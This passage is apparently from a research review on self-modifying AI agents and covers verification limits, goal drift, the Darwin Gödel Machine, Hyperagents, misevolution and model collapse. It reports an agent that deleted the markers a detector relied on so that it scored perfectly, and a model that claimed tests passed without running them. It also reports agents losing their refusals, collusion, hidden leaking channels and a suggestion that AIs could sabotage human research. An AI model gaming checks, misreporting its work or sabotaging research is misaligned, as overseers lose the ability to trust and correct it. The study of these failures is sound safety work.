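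The obstacle seems to affect even some easy rewrites of a Gödel machine. A faster proof searcher is valuable because it finds provably good rewrites sooner. But to count that as a benefit, the machine must assume that provably good rewrites are good, which its axioms cannot justify in general. People face the same limit when they trust mathematics, and they accept the assumption without proof. An agent could do the same, but its confidence in its successors would then rest on something weaker than proof.

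### What a test can guarantee

Most self-improving systems use a gate, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each proposed edit. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate can give an answer for every edit while accepting all improvements and rejecting everything else. Their proof constructs a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Nor can a randomized gate be right at least two-thirds of the time on every input.

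A gate can avoid bad edits by rejecting good ones too, as the Gödel machine does when it rejects every improvement it cannot prove. A gate that rejects every edit is perfectly safe. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can find every improvement with a limited test if it runs each of a finite number of candidates for a fixed time. But the test score can then rise with every edit while true performance falls. Suppose the test covers 100 of the 10,000 tasks that matter, and each edit fixes one tested task but breaks ten untested ones. After 20 edits, the test score has risen by 20 percentage points, but the agent can do 180 fewer tasks.

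*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the result to properties such as safety. No general procedure can decide whether such a property will survive a system's changes to itself. Adding a supervisor does not solve this if the supervisor can rewrite itself, because someone must then check the supervisor.

Both results concern procedures that must work for every possible program. Designers can restrict a lineage to edits that they know how to check, although this excludes some improvements. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about his machine, which runs for a limited time, so only what happens during that time matters.

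### Goals about changing goals

Goertzel's alternative to fixed parts is a metagoal, a goal about how the agent's other goals may change. One kind of metagoal aims for the other goals to eventually stop changing, while another lets them change only slowly. An agent could also switch between the two, holding its goals steady when it is too uncertain to manage a change.

For the first kind, Goertzel relies mainly on the contraction mapping theorem. Let *F* be the rule that turns one generation's goals into the next's, and *d* a measure of the distance between two sets of goals. If there is a constant *c* below 1 such that

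$$d(F(x),F(y))\le c\,d(x,y)$$

for every *x* and *y*, then repeated self-modification leads to a single fixed point, a set of goals that no longer changes.

The fixed point may not be the goal the designers chose. Suppose a number from 0 to 100 describes the goal, and each rewrite turns *x* into 0.8*x* + 10. The gap between any two goals shrinks by a fifth each time, so the theorem applies. A lineage that starts at 90 reaches about 54 after ten rewrites and settles at 50. Limiting the speed of change also allows the goal to end up far from where it started, since 100 rewrites that each move it by one unit can take it from one end of the scale to the other.

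The theorem also requires a measure of distance that captures what matters, but a small change in a description can make a large difference to behaviour. Goertzel only sketches his proofs and does not expect absolute guarantees. He hopes metagoals will bias advanced systems towards developing as their creators intended, and he suggests testing metagoals in existing systems.

### The two-gate rule

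A more concrete rule protects an agent's ability to learn. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that accept an edit when they can prove it immediately raises their utility. Such edits can increase a model's capacity, the range of patterns it can fit. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a flat surface have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate some set of three points in every possible way but no set of four.

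A model with enough capacity can fit its training examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so a good fit is weak evidence that it will do well on new examples. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps its general learning guarantees if and only if the capacity of every model it can reach through self-modification stays below some fixed limit. These guarantees hold for any unchanging data source that produces independent examples.

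Their two-gate rule accepts an edit only if the new model stays under a capacity limit and makes clearly fewer errors on separate validation data. Suppose there is enough of this data to measure any permitted model's error rate to within 2 percentage points. To guarantee a true improvement of at least 1 point, the rule requires a measured improvement of 5, because the old model's true error rate may be 2 points lower than measured and the new one's 2 points higher. If the error rate starts at 40 per cent and no permitted model can get below 30, the agent can make at most ten edits.

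The rule will often reject an edit that gives a real improvement of 2 or 3 points. More validation data make such rejections less common, but halving the margin of error takes about four times as many examples. The guarantee may fail unless developers set the limits before looking at the validation data.

In one experiment, an agent that kept adding capacity ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 under the two-gate rule. Large neural networks often perform well on new data despite having enough capacity to fit random labels, so exceeding the limit is not necessarily harmful. Wang and colleagues accept this for a single model but argue that the risk grows over hundreds of edits.

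The rule preserves accuracy on a fixed task but does little to constrain the goal an agent represents. In Hubinger's maze of red doors, an edit could make an agent more accurate and pass both gates while switching its goal from finding doors to finding red things.

### Whether an agent would choose not to improve

If an agent cannot secure its goals in a successor, it may have reason not to build one. Salib argues this against the common assumption that any capable AI would improve itself. The usual case for fearing advanced AI is that a more capable system may have different goals from its makers and compete with them for resources. Salib argues that an AI that made a more capable AI would face the same danger.

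Giving the successor the same training reward would not remove the danger. Salib imagines an AI that learned to value bending metal when developers rewarded it for making paper clips. Its successor, trained on the same reward, might discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure. In an experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When they supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

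Salib expects AI systems to understand this risk before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can secure their goals. He supports this order by noting that GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not yet good at AI research. He concludes that, if the choice were theirs, AI systems would stop at roughly human ability until they could secure their goals. But explaining a risk when asked is weak evidence that a system would act on it.

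When Salib posted a short version on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, commenters listed improvements that seem safe, such as buying faster processors, adding a calculator or search engine, or making temporary copies and deleting them after one task. Salib agreed that some changes carry less risk but thought those changes were less likely to transform an agent's abilities. He had also argued that a large increase in speed could itself change an agent's priorities.

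Another commenter proposed making small changes, testing after each one, and keeping backups. Salib answered that an agent whose goals had changed would not want to restore the old ones. This is a problem if the changed agent controls the backups, but an unchanged copy or a human could control them instead. They would still need a test that detects the change in goals.

Others noted that a simple goal might be easier to pass on to a successor than complicated human values, so caution about building successors could hold back the safer systems most. An agent that expected its developers to delete it might also risk building a successor that shared its goals imperfectly, since deletion would serve those goals even less.

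It is also unclear whether present systems care about their successors in this way. A participant in one online exchange gave the example of a language-model agent told to speed up code used in training AI. The agent would test whether the new code gave the same results as the old, but would be very unlikely to consider whether that code might help train a rival. AI systems that help design their successors do so because developers ask them to, so their help does not show what an agent acting on its own goals would choose.

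Selection could also favour agents that are willing to build improved successors. Suppose 99 agents in 100 refuse to do so, to protect their goals, and only replace themselves, while the remaining one founds a lineage that grows by 10 per cent per generation. That lineage would make up half the population after about 48 generations. The tendency to protect one's goals would then disappear because it reduced fitness, even though every agent that had it copied it perfectly.

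Salib thinks AI systems might prevent this by agreeing not to improve, since they could show one another their code. *Math for AI safety* describes how such an agreement could work between two copies of a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. This implication can be proved from the axioms, so by Löb's theorem it can also be proved that both cooperate. The two agents can therefore trust each other in a single decision, even though the same theorem stops an agent from fully trusting its successor.

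Such an agreement binds only the AIs that take part, so human developers could keep building more capable systems. Salib suggests that the AIs might then sabotage human research by corrupting data, adding bugs or damaging hardware.

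## What happens to the objective in agents that rewrite their own code

Developers already run agents that edit their own code, and they accept edits based on test results, not proofs. EURISKO, a forerunner that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could modify its own problem-solving rules. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, explain that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who judged the results and pruned unproductive rules. In newer systems, an automatic evaluator usually does this job.

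A modern agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the code, prompts, memory and tools around the model. Ren and colleagues note that changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model's weights.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breeds coding agents by changing their scaffolds. It started with a single agent that combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, with two simple tools, one for running commands and one for displaying or overwriting whole files.

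Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The system draws parents at random, giving each agent the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is the share of test tasks that the agent solves and *n* is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.047 for one that solves a fifth of them. Once the better agent has ten working offspring, its weight falls to 0.045. Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of reproducing.

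A second language model then reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the strongest candidates attempt another 140. Any agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, however low its score.

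Agents can change their tools, prompts and workflow, including the code they use to edit themselves. They cannot change the language model's weights, the step that proposes improvements, the tests, the rule for choosing parents or the rules of the archive.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

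| Version | Tasks solved, SWE-bench | Tasks solved, Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system, best agent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working version is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best agent solved 38.0 per cent of tasks in the Polyglot sample but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, while the first agent did about equally well on both. Picking the highest of many noisy scores probably explains part of the best agent's drop.

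The version that kept only the latest agent resembles a population of one. An agent's score did not affect whether it reproduced, so a poor edit became the starting point for the next. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and the archive let the lineage cross these fitness valleys.

The requirement that agents can still edit code acts like selection against lethal mutations. It preserves the ability to reproduce but does not protect any other function. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of new agents met the requirement. The figure was 32.5 per cent when the first agent made every edit, and also when the system kept only the latest version. Later agents may have become better editors, or their code may have become harder to break. Only the second would be mutational robustness, and the percentages do not distinguish between the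 two explanations.

The comparison with biology fails in two ways. Archived agents never die, so they have no error threshold, just as strings preserved by elitism have none. An agent also becomes less likely to reproduce as it has more offspring, so one successful lineage can't take over as quickly as it would in a flask of bacteria.

The improvements also worked outside the conditions in which they were selected. When the researchers replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0 and 33.0 per cent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2 per cent for the first agent. Its useful changes included the ability to replace a piece of text without overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task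 and choose the best. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained only about one percentage point from a switch to either of two Claude models. For coding, then, the selection criterion matched the intended function fairly well.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to correct a fault in the language model. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result as ordinary text instead of running the tool. In one case it wrote that six software tests had passed, although it had run none.

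To detect imitated tool calls, the software put markers in the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. For each task, an agent earned one point for a record with no detected imitation, and then a second if the model used tools in every call. The researchers averaged the points over three SWE-bench tasks and ran 150 iterations.

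One agent scored 1.67 by reducing the fault. Its lineage had improved how it recorded tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool results from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits without solving the problem, because it had removed the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone.

Selection can fail even when agents cannot change the selector, if they control the evidence it uses. Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring code from the agents while they edited themselves, but this did not prevent cheating, because the detector relied on markers produced by code that the agents could change. They found that cheating was more frequent when agents could see the scoring code, but gave no rates.

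Selection favoured the wrong thing here, as it did when a GenProg variant deleted the correct answers. Random mutation would seldom produce a coherent rewrite of a recording system, but a language model can do it in one edit. A comment in the new code described the change as a move from text markers to a structured format, so the edit may have been an attempt at tidier code, a deliberate evasion or something in between. Selection on the score would have favoured the edit whatever its purpose, and the researchers had to read the code to tell the agent with a perfect score from the one that had only improved.

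### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine proposes improvements through a fixed step designed for coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this step editable in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which decides how to change the program. The meta agent can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

| Component | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents, main experiments |
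|---|---|---|
| Tools, prompts and workflow | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for deciding what to change | Fixed | Editable |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tests and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Language model's weights | Fixed | Fixed |

The researchers ran each method five times and reported medians. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. They also learned to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, and to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. Their predictions reached 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 63 per cent for an existing AI reviewer. The starting agent had scored zero on this task because it did not answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from correcting the format. When the meta agent could not change, or there was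 no archive, the median score on the task stayed at zero.

Another experiment tested whether the procedure for making changes had itself improved. The researchers froze the meta agents of hyperagents evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, then gave these meta agents 50 iterations to produce an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

| Parts transferred from earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy, percentage points |
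|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Task agent only | 10 |
| Meta agent only | 62 |
| Both | 63 |

The lineage had therefore passed on a better way of producing variants, much as autoconstructive evolution was meant to do. This evidence is stronger than the anecdotal records from Spector's system because it separates the procedure from the programs it produced. The advantage may mostly be speed. When the meta agents could keep changing over 200 iterations, transferred hyperagents reached 64 per cent accuracy and new ones 61 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

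Some hyperagents developed a memory of earlier attempts, which has no counterpart in genetic inheritance. A bacterium inherits the mutations that its ancestors survived, but no record of the ones that failed or why. One hyperagent's memory included a note that the latest version accepted 94 per cent of papers and that its accuracy had dropped to 52 per cent. The note listed an excessive correction in the previous version as the cause, and the next edit made the criteria for rejection clearer.

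The researchers ran the agents in isolated containers without general internet access and limited their time, memory and computing power. They kept the final test tasks away from the agents, recorded every change and supervised the experiments. They acknowledge that hiding the test tasks does not stop agents from gaming the training score, and that such safeguards may become harder to maintain as self-improving systems grow more capable. The main results are task scores, which do not show whether the agents kept functions that no task required.

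### Safety before and after self-improvement

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked directly for such losses. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through software problems for three rounds and saved strategies in its memory. In another, a search procedure ran for 20 iterations to improve an agent's workflow on programming exercises. The researchers then tested both agents with requests for harmful code, and tried to reverse the losses by adding a cautionary instruction.

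| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In both cases, refusal went untested because the agents were improving at ordinary programming. The workflow also had a harmful side effect, because it produced three answers and could favour a more detailed one when choosing among them. In one example, it chose code that really communicated with an attacker's server over a harmless simulation. This resembles the trade-off by which Lenski's bacteria lost the ability to use ribose.

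The comparison with decaying genes is weaker for the agent with the memory, because its lost refusals are easier to recover than primates' lost ability to make vitamin C. Its model's weights had not changed, so it was still able to refuse. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references restored some of its refusals, and deleting the memories should restore the rest.

Some losses were gradual and others sudden. When language models trained themselves on coding tasks they had created, the share of their responses that were safe fell over 200 training steps. In one model, further safety training raised the share from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. The decline is consistent with the loss of a function that training did not test, but it could also come from a trade-off between safety and coding ability. The measurements do not distinguish these causes.

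A simulated customer service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds and then suddenly became unsafe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. The rating had rewarded something other than the intended service. The researchers used only ten test queries at each measurement, so the exact size of the jump in unsafe behavior is uncertain.

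Shao and colleagues also found that agents created or used tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases, averaged over eight models. But they built every case around a known type of vulnerability and reported no comparison with earlier versions of the agents, so the insecure programming may not have come from drift.

### Learning from easy problems and from other agents

An agent can abandon a useful behaviour because its recent experience makes the behaviour look wasteful. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), agents solved mathematics problems either directly, which deducted 0.2 units from their reward, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. An agent that could solve an easy problem either way therefore netted 1.0 without the tool and 0.5 with it. On a hard problem, the tool was worth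 using if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

The agents saw easy problems in each of five rounds, and their record of choices and rewards became part of their next prompt. The researchers tested them on hard problems before the first round and after every round. They had also trained two versions of the model Qwen3-4B to use the tool, using DPO and GRPO.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, start to end | Accuracy on hard problems, start to end |
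|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% to 47.1% | 32.5% to 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% to 24.8% | 54.8% to 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% to 28.7% | 62.4% to 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% to 17.2% | 59.2% to 45.2% |

The two versions trained to use the tool lost the most accuracy and ended less accurate than the untrained model. The easy problems served as an evaluator that penalised the tool, although the intended function included solving hard problems. However, no agents reproduced or died. Actions competed within one agent, so the change took five rounds instead of many generations.

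In another experiment, eight agents chose whether to collude and could see what the others had done. In one version, collusion succeeded if at least four took part. Successful colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2, failed colluders multiplied theirs by 0.8, and everyone else's capital stayed the same. If agents decide independently, a colluder breaks even on average when each of the other seven has about a 36 per cent chance of colluding. Above that level, colluders gain on average, and each new colluder increases the expected gain.

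In the four-agent version, training against collusion with GRPO lowered the initial collusion rate from 76.8 to 35.7 per cent, almost exactly the break-even level. The rate then rose over three rounds. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures discouraged further attempts. The fitness of collusion therefore depended on how common it was, and the standard error-threshold equations exclude this kind of frequency-dependent selection. Collusion also spread by imitation, so it could reach agents that had not inherited it.

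*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues more broadly, by analogy with the growth of entropy, that groups of agents cut off from outside feedback must drift away from their safety constraints. It records agents that came to accept a dangerous plan framed as hypothetical analysis. Such examples show that drift can happen, but they do not show that it is inevitable, because faithful copying or internal selection can maintain a function even in isolation.

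### Comparing an evolving agent with an unchanged twin

The same agent can behave differently each time, so a difference in its behavior before and after self-modification may be due to chance rather than drift. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each self-modifying personal assistant with a copy that could not modify itself. The assistants worked with the emails, calendar, finances and medical records of a fictional person. In the first part of each sequence, an assistant could update its instructions, memory or tools after feedback on whether it had completed a task. The researchers then switched off self-modification and tested the assistant's safety, without ever telling it how safely it had behaved.

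Across three language models and 720 tests, the evolving agents completed 47.2 per cent of tasks and their unchanged counterparts 35.7 per cent. The evolving agents also behaved unsafely in 43.9 per cent of tests, while the unchanged agents never did. This contrast partly reflects the researchers' search for tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the evolving one would fail. Among all 3,435 versions of the tasks that they tried, the evolving agents failed 32 per cent and the unchanged agents 24 per cent. This difference is better evidence that self-modification increased failures, but it does not give the failure rate in ordinary use, because these versions also came from a search for failures.

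Many failures occurred when an agent kept a rule but lost the conditions that had made it safe. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if the user selected that option. Agents that changed their tools failed 55.8 per cent of the selected tests, compared with 38.8 per cent for those that changed their instructions and 37.1 per cent for those that changed their memory. Feedback favoured completing the task and did not test safety, so helpful updates with harmful side effects could persist. Unlike a random mutation, such an update is often a sensible generalisation from too few cases.

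A monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent when the agent had changed its tools. A faulty tool can do harm even when the agent's reasoning for using it looks harmless.

Unsafe traits can also pass to other systems. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) review evidence that one model can transmit a trait to another by generating training data that does not visibly express it. They also cite agents that developed hidden communication channels through repeated feedback and leaked confidential information, without any change to their weights. They caution that similar failures in several descendants do not prove inheritance, because the descendants may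 have encountered the same cause. Showing inheritance requires tracing how the trait was passed on and testing the descendants independently.

Repair is difficult because deleting a bad memory does not remove a reusable skill the agent has already made from it. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairs also fix what the agent derived from the original fault, or whether they last once the agent starts changing again. They recommend tracking the altered memory, skill or rule over time, since blocking one harmful action does not show that its cause is gone.

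### Training on a model's own output

In some lineages, each new model inherits its predecessor's code and also trains on text or images the predecessor generated. Quality may decline from one generation to the next, which researchers call model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when training includes too little fresh real data, and describes it as inevitable when training includes none. Gong and colleagues point out that collapse is not necessarily a safety failure. A model might lose rare words and still refuse harmful requests.

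Part of the mechanism is the same as genetic drift. Suppose a model learns how often words occur from a sample of 1,000 words, then generates 1,000 words for its successor to learn from. A word with a frequency of one in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the sample, in which case no later model in the lineage will produce it. Variety, measured as the chance that two randomly drawn words differ, falls on average to 1 − 1/*n* of its previous value each generation for samples of size *n*. With samples of 1,000 words, about 37 per cent of the original variety remains after 1,000 generations.

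Real data can restore what the lineage has lost, as recombination with an intact genome can. If a share *m* of each sample comes fresh from the real source, the loss of variety settles at roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+2nm}$$

With *n* = 1,000 and *m* = 1 per cent, this is about 5 per cent. Actual models need more protection than this calculation suggests, because they also make systematic errors when they fit their data. Unlike genetic drift, which has no preferred direction, these errors can push every generation the same way.

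Developers can also add each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a review of earlier work, that this accumulation can keep errors within bounds. The paper itself studies a different remedy, in which an outside verifier, such as a person or a better model, accepts or rejects each generated example.

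In one experiment, an image generator was trained on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained on its own output for 40 rounds. Its digits degraded badly and lost variety without a verifier, but became clearer and more realistic with one. The verifier had added information that the original 500 images did not contain.

Yi and colleagues proved that, in a simple statistical model, repeated training of this kind converges on the centre of the verifier's beliefs. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's beliefs centre on 9.5, and the first model estimates 8. Retraining improves the estimate by moving it towards 9.5, but it would have worsened a first estimate of 10.1. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate moves but not where it ends up, much as more search only brings agents to a wrong target sooner.

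*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) also finds that training on verified output can improve a model without more real answers, but only under suitable conditions. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that each of these remedies assumes that developers control the training loop, know which model generated the data, or have labels to check it against. These assumptions may all be false for a developer who collects text from the internet.
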